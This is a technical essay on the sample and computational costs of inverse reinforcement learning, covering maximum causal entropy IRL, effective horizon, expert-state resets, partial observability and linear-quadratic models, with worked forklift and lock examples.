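The grid is easier to learn than the tree because its squares have much in common, whereas testing fifteen of the tree's leaves reveals nothing about the sixteenth. If the learner knows that a fixed share of moves on the grid are random and the rest work as intended, the only unknown is that share. A thousand moves anywhere on the grid are enough to estimate it to within about three percentage points.

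Few physical tasks are like the tree. Neighbouring roads have similar speed limits, and a forklift handles much the same in every aisle. Medicine may come closer. To tell whether a doctor's choices maximize survival, an observer must know whether some other treatment, perhaps one drug at one stage of the illness, would have done better. If the doctor never uses that treatment and similar drugs are a poor guide to its effects, it is like a hidden leaf. Even then, trials and knowledge of biology usually provide clues that are unavailable in the tree.

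The observer in a hospital also can't experiment freely, which makes the problem worse than the theorem implies. Lazzati and colleagues give an example with two actions, where the first is the only one the expert takes and the only one in the records. The second action leads either to the same state as the first or to a state where the reward being tested equals 1. The score is 0 in one case and 1 in the other, and even infinitely many records wouldn't show which case is true. Their offline version of the algorithm therefore reports the best and worst scores consistent with the data.

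### Conditions that a particular problem may meet

An instance-dependent bound for IRL would need a measurable property that makes some problems require fewer samples than the worst case. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this property is usually the gap in value between the best action and the next best. If the gap is large, the learner can stop sampling early, because small estimation errors can't change which action ranks first. Metelli and colleagues list the equivalent for IRL as an open question. The gap depends on the reward, which the learner doesn't know in IRL.

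One way around this is to assume, as Komanduru and Honorio do, that some reward makes the expert's action better than every alternative by at least a fixed margin β. The learner then only has to estimate transitions well enough to preserve the ranking, so the required precision depends on β. According to Metelli and colleagues, Komanduru and Honorio proved in 2021 that even these problems need at least on the order of S log S trajectories when there are two actions. Going from 100 to 200 states multiplies this bound by 2.3, compared with almost four for the bound on the feasible set. But Komanduru and Honorio require the learner to find only one reward from a finite list, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the margin.

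A margin is also a stronger assumption than it looks. On the 5-by-5 grid without random moves, going up and going right are equally good in sixteen of the 25 squares for an agent that just wants to reach the corner. A reward for reaching the corner, the obvious explanation of the agent's behaviour, therefore has no margin. A reward of 1 for each move that matches the expert's has a margin everywhere, but it fails as soon as a wall blocks the route.

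Restricting the rewards can also make the estimate unstable. Without restrictions, a small error in the transition probabilities causes only a small error in the feasible set. Metelli and colleagues show that this no longer holds if every reward must have a given margin, or if rewards may depend only on the state. Suppose an expert chooses between two doors. The door it picks leads to room X with probability 0.51 and to room Y otherwise, and the other door leads to each room with probability 0.5. If rewards depend only on the room, X must be worth at least as much as Y. A learner who estimates the 0.51 as 0.49 would conclude that Y must be worth at least as much as X.

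Another option is to assume the expert acts slightly randomly. In entropy-regularized models, the expert chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the value of the action and λ sets the amount of randomness. Small changes in the reward then cause small changes in behaviour, and no single observation can rule out a reward.

This assumption also removes the courier's exception. If λ = 0.25 and θ = 1, the courier leaves about 1.8% of parcels at the door. A learner who knows λ can count these parcels over 1,000 visits to any mixture of addresses and estimate θ to within about 0.12. The number of addresses doesn't matter, and in this simple case the feasible set shrinks to a single value of θ.

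The amount of data needed now depends on how rare the expert's unusual choices are. Zhao and colleagues need a related condition for a different reason. When their learner sees only the action the expert picks, it has to discover every action the expert ever uses, and part of the data requirement grows with one over the probability of the rarest action. For the courier with θ = 1, reducing λ from 0.25 to 0.05 cuts the exceptions to about one parcel in 500 million. A learner watching that courier would see only ringing and could infer only that θ is large compared with λ.

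## The cost of planning inside the learning loop

Estimating the courier's θ takes no planning, because each delivery is over after one choice. A forklift driver makes a long series of choices, so to test a guess at the driver's reward, a learner first has to work out how someone with that reward would drive. Most IRL algorithms therefore run a planning loop inside a learning loop. The inner loop works out good behaviour for the current guess, and the outer loop compares that behaviour with the expert's and adjusts the guess. An algorithm that adjusts its guess 100 times has to solve 100 planning problems.

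### Guess, plan, compare, adjust

Brian Ziebart introduced maximum causal entropy IRL, which *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) calls the most popular formulation of IRL. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum θ·φ(s,a) of known features, such as moves made and crossings used. A policy's feature counts are its average totals of these features per episode. If the learner's policy has the same feature counts as the expert's, it earns the same total reward on average under the true weights, whatever those are.

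Many policies can match the expert's feature counts. The method chooses the one whose actions are most random, so that it assumes no more about the expert than the data require. It counts only the randomness of the actions, because also counting the randomness of their outcomes would favour risky actions.

For an episode of T steps, the planner starts with V = 0 after the last step and works backwards:

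$$Q_t(s,a)=\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)+\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}(s')],\qquad V_t(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q_t(s,a)},\qquad \pi_t(a\mid s)=e^{Q_t(s,a)-V_t(s)}.$$

Q is the value of an action, V is the value of a state, and π is the probability that the modelled expert takes the action. Ordinary planning sets V to the largest Q, whereas the logarithm gives a "soft" maximum. If two actions have Q values of 3 and 1, V is 3.13 and the model takes the better action 88% of the time. Wu and Choudhury (2024), in *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping*, derive this formula for two actions by finding the mixture that maximizes expected value plus a bonus for randomness.

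The outer loop then adjusts the weights by a step of size η:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\bigl(\text{expert's feature counts}-\text{model's feature counts}\bigr).$$

In the simplest case, where each action has only one possible outcome, the model gives each complete route a probability proportional to e raised to the route's total reward. The log-probability of the expert's route is therefore its total reward minus the logarithm of a sum over all routes. Slightly raising a feature's weight increases the total reward in proportion to the expert's count of that feature, and increases the logarithm in proportion to the model's average count. The expert's count minus the model's average count therefore gives the direction in which to adjust the weight to make the expert's route more probable.

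Suppose a forklift driver can take a six-move route through a crowded crossing or an eight-move detour around it, and takes the detour on 80% of trips. The owner sets the penalty for each move at 1, so only the weight on crossings has to be learned. With an initial weight of zero, the model predicts that the driver will use the crossing on 88% of trips, but the driver uses it on 20%. With a learning rate of η = 1, the first update lowers the weight by the difference, 0.68. After 20 updates the weight is −3.33 and the predicted rate is 21%. The two rates match at a weight of −3.39.

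When the reward is linear in its features, the outer problem of fitting the reward is convex, so small enough steps can't get stuck at a local optimum that isn't global. Most of the computation goes into making a new plan for every update.

### Planning with a map

If the learner knows where every action leads, each backward sweep takes about A × S² operations, as in ordinary planning. Computing the model's feature counts takes a similar forward sweep for each step. With T = 20, each guess takes 20 backward and 20 forward sweeps, which is still trivial on the 5-by-5 grid.

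The computing time for a larger problem depends on how many states each action can lead to. With a million states and four actions, a sweep takes 4 trillion operations if each action can lead to any state. At a billion operations a second, 100 guesses would take about six months. If each action can lead to at most five states, a sweep takes 20 million operations and the same 100 guesses take 80 seconds. Roads and warehouse aisles limit the next states in this way, since a vehicle can only reach a neighbouring place in one move.

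Some methods save computation by updating the reward without fully solving each planning problem. *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sevriukov, Barabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes a single-loop method by Zeng and colleagues (2022), which alternates one step of policy improvement with one reward update and has a convergence guarantee. The paper instead solves the planning problem approximately, then calculates how the solution would change if the reward changed, which gives a more accurate direction for the next update. For a policy with 10,000 parameters, the exact calculation stores a matrix of 100 million numbers, while a compressed version with 50 rows stores 500,000. On two standard control problems, including balancing a pole on a cart, the resulting policies were competitive with those from the single-loop method.

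These shortcuts reduce the work per update, but they don't reveal where unfamiliar actions lead. Learning that can take far more work than any of the calculations above.

### Searching without a map

Suppose a lock has four buttons and opens only after the right sequence of 20 presses. Nothing happens until the last press, so trying a wrong sequence rules out only that sequence. There are 4²⁰ sequences, or about 1.1 trillion.

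Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, prove that this is as bad as it gets in a deterministic environment, where each action always has the same result. To have an even chance of finding the best behaviour, a learner needs at most

$$T\left\lceil \frac{A^T}{2}\right\rceil$$

steps, and for every algorithm there is some environment that requires almost exactly this many. For A = 4 and T = 20, this comes to 1.1 × 10¹³ steps. A simulator running a million steps a second would need about four months. An IRL algorithm that started a fresh search for each of 100 guesses would need about 35 years.

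This worst case needs an enormous number of states, because every partial sequence of presses is a different state. In a deterministic environment with few states, a learner can explore systematically in at most S × A × T steps, which is 2,000 for the 5-by-5 grid without random moves. But many environments have millions of states, and the most popular algorithms explore by acting partly at random. Random exploration can take exponentially long in theory, but these algorithms often work.

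### Learning from random play

To find out why, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan built BRIDGE, a collection of 155 deterministic environments from Atari games, Procgen games and MiniGrid puzzles. They listed every state of each environment, up to tens of millions, so they could calculate the exact value of every action. They also ran PPO, a common deep reinforcement learning algorithm, for five million steps in each environment.

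They also calculated the value of each action if the player acted at random afterwards. Always choosing the action with the highest such value was optimal in 104 of the 155 environments, including 80 of the 95 that PPO solved. PPO therefore solved 77% of the environments with this property and 29% of those without it.

Random play can be informative because a good position is often good even for a bad player. A chess novice who starts a queen ahead wins more often than one who starts level. Scores from random games therefore help to rank the games' first moves.

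Laidlaw and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP). To choose the next action, it does the following:

1. It lists every possible sequence of the next k actions.
2. For each sequence, it plays m episodes. Each episode repeats the actions already chosen, follows the sequence and then continues at random.
3. It finds the sequence with the highest average total reward and keeps only its first action.

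It does this T times, once for each step of the final plan. Every episode takes T steps, so the total cost is

$$T^2A^k m = T^2A^H,\qquad H=k+\log_A m.$$

The effective horizon is the smallest H for which GORP has at least an even chance of finding the best behaviour. It combines how far ahead the planner must search exhaustively with how many random continuations it needs to judge the results. The amount of planning work grows exponentially only in H, which may be much smaller than T.

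Consider an environment with A = 4 and T = 20 in which total rewards lie between 0 and 1, and it is optimal to choose the action with the highest average total reward when random play follows. Suppose the best action at each step leads the next best by 0.1 on this average. A standard bound on averages shows that about 1,150 random continuations per action are enough for an even chance of getting all 20 choices right. This takes 1.8 million steps in total, which the simulator completes in two seconds instead of four months. The effective horizon is at most about 6.

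It matters how far the best action leads under random play, as well as whether it leads. Choosing the action that does best under random play is optimal even for the lock, because pressing the right first button makes a player more likely to open it by accident. But that chance is still only one in 275 billion, so estimating it takes about as long as trying every sequence. If the lock instead gave a point for each correct press until the first mistake, one trial per button would be enough, and GORP would open it in 1,600 presses. This would still be true if the lock gave all the points at the end, because a trial's total includes late rewards.

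A less artificial example is the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions. The worst-case bound is about 10²⁵ steps. The effective horizon is at most 10.2, which reduces the bound to about 180 million steps. PPO needs fewer than 1.5 million, so this bound is still more than a hundred times too high. Across the collection, the bound based on the effective horizon is typically within a factor of 31 of what PPO needs, while the worst-case bound is typically off by a factor of 72 billion.

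These results explain a good deal about the benchmarks, but designers probably chose many of those benchmarks because a player can make progress by experimenting. Calculating the effective horizon also requires a full table of the environment, so an engineer usually can't check it in advance. This makes it more useful for explaining success than for testing whether a new problem is easy.

Random outcomes require a different algorithm, because replaying the same actions can lead to a different state. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) use SQIRL, which fits a function, such as a neural network, to the results of random play and then improves its estimates with a few rounds of lookahead. They modified the 155 environments so that each step had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. In more than half of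 them, choosing the action that would be best if all later actions were random still earned at least 95% of the best possible return. SQIRL succeeded in 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN, another standard algorithm, could solve, and in none where both failed.

### Planning for the wrong rewards

An IRL algorithm has to plan for each reward function it guesses, and most of the guesses are wrong. The effective horizon depends on the reward, so an environment that is easy under the expert's true reward can be hard under some of the guesses.

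For example, suppose a forklift loses 1 point by entering a side aisle, where it can deliver a pallet by making five particular moves, with four options each time. Staying out earns nothing. If the current guess assigns 10 points to a delivery, entering is worthwhile. But a forklift that moved at random after entering would succeed only once in 1,024 tries, for an average of 0.01 points, which is less than the point it lost by entering. Random play therefore favours staying out, and the planner has to search five moves ahead exhaustively to find that entering is better. If a later guess raises the delivery reward to 2,000, with the same warehouse and features, random play favours entering without any further search.

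Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* that the worst case carries over to IRL. Their example is a tree that, like the lock, branches A ways at each of T steps. The expert always goes left, and each candidate reward gives 1 point at a single leaf and nothing elsewhere. Standard IRL algorithms need at least on the order of Aᵀ steps to get within half of the expert's performance, because they have to search the tree for the leaf rewarded under the current guess. Even if they can recognize that leaf, they have to find the moves that lead there.

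The true reward in this proof is for reaching a single leaf, so the task would be hard even for a learner that knew the reward. The difficulty becomes specific to IRL when the true reward is easy to plan for but the learner also considers hard ones. For example, the true reward might give a point for every left turn until the first mistake, while the learner also considers rewards for single leaves. Trying one of those may require an exponential search. Wu, Swamy and colleagues point out in *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that a learned reward may put a point on an arbitrary leaf just because of how the algorithm initialized it.

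The choice of candidate rewards can also make planning easier. For example, a reward for copying the expert can subtract a point for every move the expert avoids. If the expert has exactly one preferred move in each state, a player acting at random collects the same average penalty from every state, so the preferred move always scores exactly 1 point more than any other if random play follows. But this reward fails when a wall blocks the expert's usual route, so the easiest rewards to plan for can be the least useful under new conditions.

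Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan measured the effective horizon for the benchmarks' original rewards and for 77 versions of the MiniGrid puzzles with extra intermediate rewards. They didn't measure it for the rewards an IRL algorithm guesses as it learns, so their results show that planning for sensible rewards is often easy, but not that the whole IRL loop is.

### Starting from where the expert has been

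The demonstrations show which states a successful agent visits, which is information a standard inner loop does not use. Swamy and colleagues use these states as starting points. One of their algorithms, Moment Matching by Dynamic Programming, learns a separate policy for each step, working backwards. It first places the learner in states the expert visited at the final step and finds what to do there. It then starts one step earlier, tries a random action, and continues with the policy already learned for the final step. At each stage, it chooses a policy that does nearly as well as the expert under whichever candidate reward gives the largest difference between them.

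If the candidate reward is for opening the lock, the learner starts just before the last press and tries the four buttons. It then starts two presses before the end, tries the four buttons again and follows each with the last press it has learned. Working backward in this way takes at most 840 presses instead of 10¹³.

Copying the demonstration would open the lock without any practice, so the method needs an advantage over copying. In an example from Swamy and colleagues, the agent has to stay in the top two of three rows, and the expert stays in the middle one. Suppose the learner's policy for the second step sometimes slips down a row. A learner that copies the expert goes straight first, so a slip takes it into the bottom row. A learner that practises with its own second-step policy discovers that it should go up first, because a slip then only takes it back to the middle.

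In general, each stage needs at most a constant multiple of

$$\frac{T^3A^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{|\Pi|\,|\mathcal F|}{\delta}$$

steps, where |Π| and |F| are the numbers of candidate policies and rewards, ε is the allowed error at that stage and 1 − δ is the required confidence. This is polynomial in T even if the number of policies is exponential, because only its logarithm appears.

A polynomial bound can still be large. If the learner of a 20-press lock may lose at most half the prize, the guarantee for all the stages together is about 10¹⁴ steps before the unspecified constant, which is more than it takes to search every sequence. The guarantee compares better at longer horizons. For 40 presses it is about 5 × 10¹⁶ steps, while exhaustive search takes 2 × 10²⁵. The method can also do much better than its guarantee, as the 840 presses show.

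Swamy and colleagues prove that the planner only has to do about as well as the expert under each guessed reward. It can therefore avoid an exhaustive search for the best behaviour. If a guess rewards a leaf the expert never visits, the expert earns nothing there, and the learner can match that without finding the leaf.

One drawback is that mistakes can compound. An average error of ε per stage can reduce the total reward by as much as εT², because one early mistake may take the learner somewhere it has never practised. In standard IRL, the learner always practises from the real starting point, and the loss grows only in proportion to T. Swamy and colleagues therefore also propose FILTER, which starts some practice episodes from the expert's states and others from the real starting point.

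The researchers tested FILTER on five simulated control tasks, including mazes for a four-legged robot, with 25 demonstrations for each. In four of the five, it found good policies significantly faster than a strong standard IRL method. Starting every episode from the expert's states worked best in the mazes, where exploration is hard, but starting half of them there worked better for walking and running. Plain copying matched the expert on the walking and running tasks until the researchers made them harder by replacing some of the learner's actions with random ones, so the results don't show that every control task needs FILTER.

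The main assumption is that the learner can start from any state the expert visited. Most simulators allow this, but it can be impossible with a physical robot. Wu and colleagues give the example of a robot learning a backflip, where nobody can start the robot in mid-air, halfway through the flip.

### Staying close to the demonstrations

A learner that can't start from the expert's states can still learn from the expert's recorded transitions. Deep reinforcement learning algorithms often store past transitions in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. Wu and Choudhury add the expert's transitions to this buffer, so the learner sees high-reward states before it can reach them. They also use the expert's next action when estimating the value of a state, in case it is better than the learner's current choice. On four simulated locomotion tasks, the learner reached 70% of the expert's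 performance 2.13 to 18 times faster than with standard maximum-entropy IRL.

This advice doesn't prevent an exponential search, because a learner told that the leftmost path of the tree is good may still search all the others for a better one. Wu and colleagues therefore make the planner pessimistic, meaning that it assigns low values to actions for which it has no data. If rewards are at least −1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the lowest possible value is −10. A planner that assigns this value to every turn the expert never took doesn't need to search the rest of the tree.

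Wu and colleagues use algorithms from offline reinforcement learning, which are designed to learn from a fixed set of records without relying on guesses about anything outside it. After each round of planning, the learner tries its new policy in the environment and adds the results to the records. It can therefore learn to recover from small mistakes, which a learner using only the expert's records couldn't do. Wu and colleagues report that the method matches the expert on standard locomotion tasks with significantly less practice than earlier methods, and that better offline algorithms tend to produce better IRL.

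Both of these shortcuts can leave errors in the reward. Suppose the current guess gives 1 point to the expert's leaf and 2 points to a distant leaf that the expert never visits. A planner that searched the whole tree would go to the distant leaf, and the outer loop would lower the reward there because the expert doesn't visit it. A pessimistic planner never goes there, so the outer loop doesn't correct the guess. Starting from the expert's states can also miss the leaf if reaching it takes several particular moves away from the expert's path.

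The reduction in planning comes partly from leaving some of the reward untested. This does little harm if the goal is to imitate the expert in the same environment, which is what Swamy, Wu and their colleagues test. It matters more if someone later gives the learned reward to a planner that searches widely. That planner may find a plan that the untested part of the reward wrongly favors, such as a delivery route that cuts across a playground.

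### Planning less far ahead

A learner can also make each plan cheaper by ignoring the distant future. On the 5-by-5 grid, lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.8 cuts the number of sweeps needed for a thousandfold reduction in error from 66 to 31. The route-learning system in Google Maps also limits how far ahead its expensive planner looks. One might expect this to make the inferred reward worse, but Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that it often makes it better when demonstrations are scarce. (Their "effective horizon" is the planning horizon the learner chooses to use, which is a different quantity from the one GORP defines.)

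Suppose the expert's true discount factor is γ₀ and the learner uses a smaller one, γ. Xu and colleagues bound the value lost by following the learned reward instead of the expert's policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

$$\frac{2R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{S\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{2\delta}}+\frac{\gamma_0-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\gamma)}\,R,$$

where R is the largest possible reward, N is the number of expert choices the learner sees, and |Π_γ| is the number of policies that are optimal for some candidate reward. The first term is the error from having too little data, which grows as the learner looks further ahead. The second is the error from being more short-sighted than the expert, which disappears when γ = γ₀.

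For the grid, let γ₀ = 0.9, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, and allow all quadrillion policies. The largest possible loss is 10 points. With 8,000 expert choices, the bound is 10 if the learner uses the true discount factor and 7.5 if it uses 0.8. With 50,000 choices, the bounds are 4 and 6, so the true discount factor has the better guarantee. These bounds may be far above the actual loss, but they show why the best horizon depends on the amount of data.

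Xu and colleagues also argue that looking less far ahead leaves fewer policies to choose from, which reduces overfitting. But the number of policies can fall only if something restricts the candidate rewards, such as a short list of features. If a reward can favour any action in any state, every deterministic policy is optimal, at every discount factor, for the reward that gives 1 for following it. The calculation for the grid doesn't rely on a smaller number of policies.

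Since the true discount factor is usually unknown, Xu and colleagues choose one by cross-validation. They hide some of the expert's choices, learn a reward from the rest with each of several discount factors, and keep the factor whose reward best predicts the hidden choices. They added this step to Ng and Russell's linear programming method and to maximum-entropy IRL, and the results on four tasks supported their analysis. But the hidden choices come from the same environment as the rest, so a short-sighted reward could predict the hidden choices of a warehouse's drivers and still fail to predict where they would go after the owner moved the loading dock.

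## Assumptions about states

Starting from the expert's states or planning less far ahead reduces the computation needed to plan over a given set of states. Engineers usually reduce it much more by choosing how to define the states. A forklift has a position, a speed, a load, a battery charge and a driver who may be tired, and a model that included everything about it would be too large to plan with. Practitioners therefore assume that only some facts matter, that the expert can see them, and that the reward depends on them in a simple way.

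### A finite list without a past

The standard MDP has a finite number of states, S, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. Arora and Doshi call it by far the most popular model of the expert in IRL. Ng and Russell's linear program relies on it, and so does maximum causal entropy IRL when it stores its values in a table. These assumptions save computation because the planner can keep one value per state, as on the 5-by-5 grid, without tracking how the agent got there.

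*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that planning in a Markov decision process can be done in polynomial time but is among the hardest problems that can. Highly parallel computers therefore most likely can't make it dramatically faster, though they can if every action has only one possible outcome.

Polynomial time in the number of states, S, can still be far too long, because S grows exponentially with the number of facts in the state. Suppose a warehouse forklift can be in any of 100 places, loaded or empty, and at one of ten battery levels, which makes 2,000 states. Recording which of ten loading docks are occupied raises the number to about 2 million, and with thirty docks it is about 2 trillion, though a description of the docks still fits on one page. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* reports that when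 a system has a very short description of this kind, computing the best policy provably takes more than polynomial time in the length of the description. This result doesn't rely on the unproved conjecture that P ≠ NP, as a lower bound based on NP-hardness would.

The Markov assumption fails when behavior depends on past events that the state doesn't record. Suppose drivers slow down late in a shift. If the state omits the hours worked, drivers in the same state will choose different speeds early and late in the shift, and the learner can only treat the difference as noise. Adding the number of whole hours worked, from 0 to 8, fixes this but multiplies the number of states by nine.

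### When the expert can't see the state

The standard model also assumes that the expert knows the state. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent receives only an observation, such as a sound or a camera image, whose probability depends on the hidden state.

In the Tiger problem, a standard test, an agent faces two doors. One hides a prize worth 10 points, and the other hides a tiger. The agent loses 100 points if it opens the tiger's door. Each time it listens, it loses 1 point and hears a growl that indicates the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. After one growl from the left, opening the right-hand door is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points on average. After two growls from the left, the probability that the tiger is there rises to 0.97, and opening the right-hand door is worth 6.7 points on average. With the usual discount factor of 0.75, the best policy is to listen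 until the agent has heard two more growls from one side than from the other.

An observer who assumes that the agent can see the tiger will misread this behaviour. When the tiger is on the left, the agent sometimes listens and sometimes opens the right-hand door, so the observer would have to conclude, as with the courier's one exception, that the agent is indifferent between the two actions.

Hidden states also make planning much harder. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning for a limited number of steps becomes PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This class, PSPACE, includes all of NP. Even if an agent had unlimited computation in advance, it most likely could not act optimally afterwards with polynomial time and memory. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* (2000)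 shows that planning is still at least as hard as every problem in NP when the agent is limited to policies with a short description.

*On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* proves that the problem is undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited, meaning that no program, however slow, can always determine whether some policy reaches a given total reward.

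| What the agent observes | Number of steps | Finding the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| The state | Limited or unlimited | Polynomial in the number of states |
| Nothing | Limited | NP-complete |
| Noisy signals, using only small policies | Limited | Between NP and PSPACE |
| Noisy signals | Limited | PSPACE-complete |
| Noisy signals | Unlimited | Undecidable |

The result in the last row also holds with discounting, but then it only rules out exact answers. If γ = 0.9 and no reward exceeds 1, the rewards after the first 66 steps add less than 0.01 to the total. A planner that accepts an error of that size can ignore the later steps and solve the problem with a limited horizon, though this limited problem is still hard.

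Planning is hard because the planner has to plan for beliefs instead of states. A belief assigns a probability to every state. An agent that doesn't know which of the grid's 25 squares it is in has to track 25 probabilities. Even if each probability is a multiple of 0.1, there are 131 million possible beliefs.

### Inferring rewards from an expert with limited information

Ng and Russell could test a reward for their grid with 75 comparisons. When states are hidden, the expert's policy has to do at least as well as infinitely many others, at infinitely many beliefs about the state. Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, made the problem manageable by assuming that the expert follows a small flowchart. Each box names an action, and each observation has an arrow to the next box. The best policy for the Tiger problem needs five boxes: one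 for the start, two for having heard one more growl from one side than the other, and two for opening the doors.

Their fastest method compares the expert's flowchart with variants that redirect a single arrow, and only at beliefs the expert reaches. If the expert uses every action, a flowchart with N boxes and Z possible observations has at most N²Z such variants. Allowing every combination of arrows would give A × Nᶻ new boxes to compare, where A is the number of possible actions. For a navigation puzzle called Heaven/Hell, with 20 states, 11 observations and an 18-box flowchart, the two counts are 3,260 and 257 trillion. The fastest method solved this puzzle in about six seconds, and the slower methods couldn't solve it.

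These comparisons can miss a better policy that differs from the expert's in several places. In all five of Choi and Kim's tests, however, the expert's policy was as good under the learned reward as the best policy their planner could find. In four of the tests, planning with the learned reward also earned as much true reward as the expert did. The exception was Rock Sample, in which a rover decides which rocks to collect. Choi and Kim suspect that their rule for choosing among the many rewards that fit caused the failure. If so, the problem was reward ambiguity, which more computing power would not have fixed.

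Rock Sample was also the largest test, with 129 states. The flowchart method needs the expert's complete policy. When Choi and Kim had only a record of actions and observations, they went back to planning for each guess at the reward, using an approximate POMDP planner. *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (2021) addresses the further complication that the expert and the learner may have different information.

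Most robots avoid POMDP planning. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which the robot combines its sensor readings into an estimate of the state, then plans using that estimate. IRL research often makes the same simplification. For example, the method of Sevriukov and colleagues (2026) models the expert's choice as depending only on the current state, with nothing hidden.

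This works well if the estimate is accurate and recent. Gammelli and colleagues describe a drone that updates its three-dimensional map about twice a second. At 10 metres a second, it can travel about five metres between updates. They also describe newer systems that learn to choose actions directly from sensor readings, which makes estimation and planning harder to separate. Such a robot still has to work out what is around it, but its designer may no longer have an explicit list of states for defining a reward.

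Treating the estimate as the truth also hides the purpose of actions taken to gain information. Suppose forklift drivers slow down at a blind corner to look for traffic. A learner that assumes they can already see the traffic may infer that they dislike driving fast near that corner. If the owner installs a mirror, the drivers will speed up, but the learned reward will still predict that they slow down.

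### Dividing a continuous world into cells

A planner that stores one value per state needs a finite list of states, so engineers divide positions, angles and speeds into bins. With ten bins per quantity, six quantities give a million cells. A robot arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven velocities, which give 10¹⁴ cells. Storing an eight-byte number for each cell would take 800 terabytes. If the torque at each joint also has ten settings, there are ten million actions, and one sweep through the table takes 10²¹ evaluations, or about 30,000 years at a billion evaluations per second.

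Ten bins are also coarse. If a joint can turn all the way round, each bin covers 36 degrees, so the tip of a one-metre arm can move 60 centimetres while the joint stays in the same bin.

In *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, Levine and Koltun (2012) used simulated arms to test a maximum-entropy method that divides states and actions into a grid. The method could handle an arm with two links, which has four state dimensions, though with considerable error. A third link adds two more dimensions, which made the method intractable.

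Bins can also break the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. An arm that turns 10 degrees per step takes between one and four steps to leave a 36-degree bin, depending on where in the bin it started. The model records only the bin, so it treats the time of leaving as random, even though the arm's earlier positions would predict it.

Grids remain practical on a flat floor, and Gammelli and colleagues include grid-based planning among the standard methods. A warehouse floor of 100 by 50 metres, divided into 10-centimetre squares with 36 headings each, has 18 million cells. If each of four actions leads to at most five cells, a sweep takes 360 million operations, or about a third of a second.

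### A few features instead of a number for every state

Even if rewards depend only on the state, a warehouse model with 2 million states has up to 2 million unknown rewards. Most IRL methods, including maximum causal entropy IRL and Choi and Kim's methods for recorded behaviour, make the reward a weighted sum of d known features, so only the d weights are unknown. According to Arora and Doshi, a helicopter project learned a pilot's preferences over 24 features. Twelve numbers describe a helicopter's position, orientation and velocities, so a reward table with ten bins for each number would have 10¹² entries.

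This assumption reduces the amount of expert data needed and makes it easier to adjust the guess, but it doesn't make planning cheaper. A planner with three weights and 2 million states still has to compute 2 million values for each guess. (Linear MDPs also require linear transitions, which is a much stronger condition.)

An engineer usually chooses the features, and a bad choice can make the right reward impossible to express. Suppose drivers like to stay about two metres behind the vehicle in front. If the only feature is the distance x, the reward can favour being closer or further away, but it can't favour two metres. Adding x² as a second feature solves the problem, because the reward only has to be linear in the weights, not in the distance. It can then be −(x − 2)², which is highest at two metres and equals −x² + 4x − 4, a weighted sum of x², x and a constant.

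Levine and Koltun tested how much the choice of features matters. In one task, the true reward had a peak in the centre of the arm's workspace and four pits around it. A weighted sum of features could reproduce this shape when the features were 25 bumps spaced evenly over the workspace, but not when they were only the coordinates of the arm's tip. A second version of their method used a Gaussian process, a flexible way of fitting curves, to learn a nonlinear function of the features. This version succeeded even with the coordinates alone, but the linear version needed fewer demonstrations when its features were good.

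A neural network can learn its own features from raw inputs, so it could learn the two-metre preference without being given x². But it has many more parameters to fit, and the fitting problem is no longer convex, so the learner can get stuck at a poor solution. An engineer still has to choose the inputs. If they don't include a measurement of noise, the network can't learn that drivers avoid it, except through something correlated with noise, such as the location of a machine.

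### Linear motion and quadratic costs

Features make the reward simpler without removing the need for a table of states. One classic pair of assumptions removes the table. If the state x and the action u are lists of continuous numbers, the linear-quadratic model assumes that

$$x_{t+1}=Fx_t+Gu_t,\qquad \text{cost}_t=x_t^{\mathsf T}Qx_t+u_t^{\mathsf T}Ru_t,$$

where F, G, Q and R are fixed matrices. The next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and the cost rises with the square of the distance from a target and the square of the effort. The lowest achievable future cost is then also quadratic in the state, and the best action is a linear function of the state. For the seven-joint arm's 14 dimensions, the planner stores a 14-by-14 matrix for each step instead of 10¹⁴ values, and updating it takes some thousands of multiplications.

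The inverse problem can be just as easy. Suppose a forklift is x metres from the middle of an aisle and the driver can move it sideways by u metres per step, so the next position is x + u. The cost of each step is qx² + u², and the learner wants to find q. If the lowest future cost is px², the driver's best choice is to correct a share K = p/(1 + p) of the error each time, and p has to satisfy p = q + p/(1 + p). Combining the two equations gives

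$$q=\frac{K^2}{1-K}.$$

A driver who corrects half the error at each step has q = 0.5, and one who corrects 90% has q = 8.1. The learner measures K and calculates q from it, without having to solve a planning problem for each candidate value. It learns only the relative weight the driver gives to position and effort, because multiplying both weights by the same number wouldn't change the behaviour.

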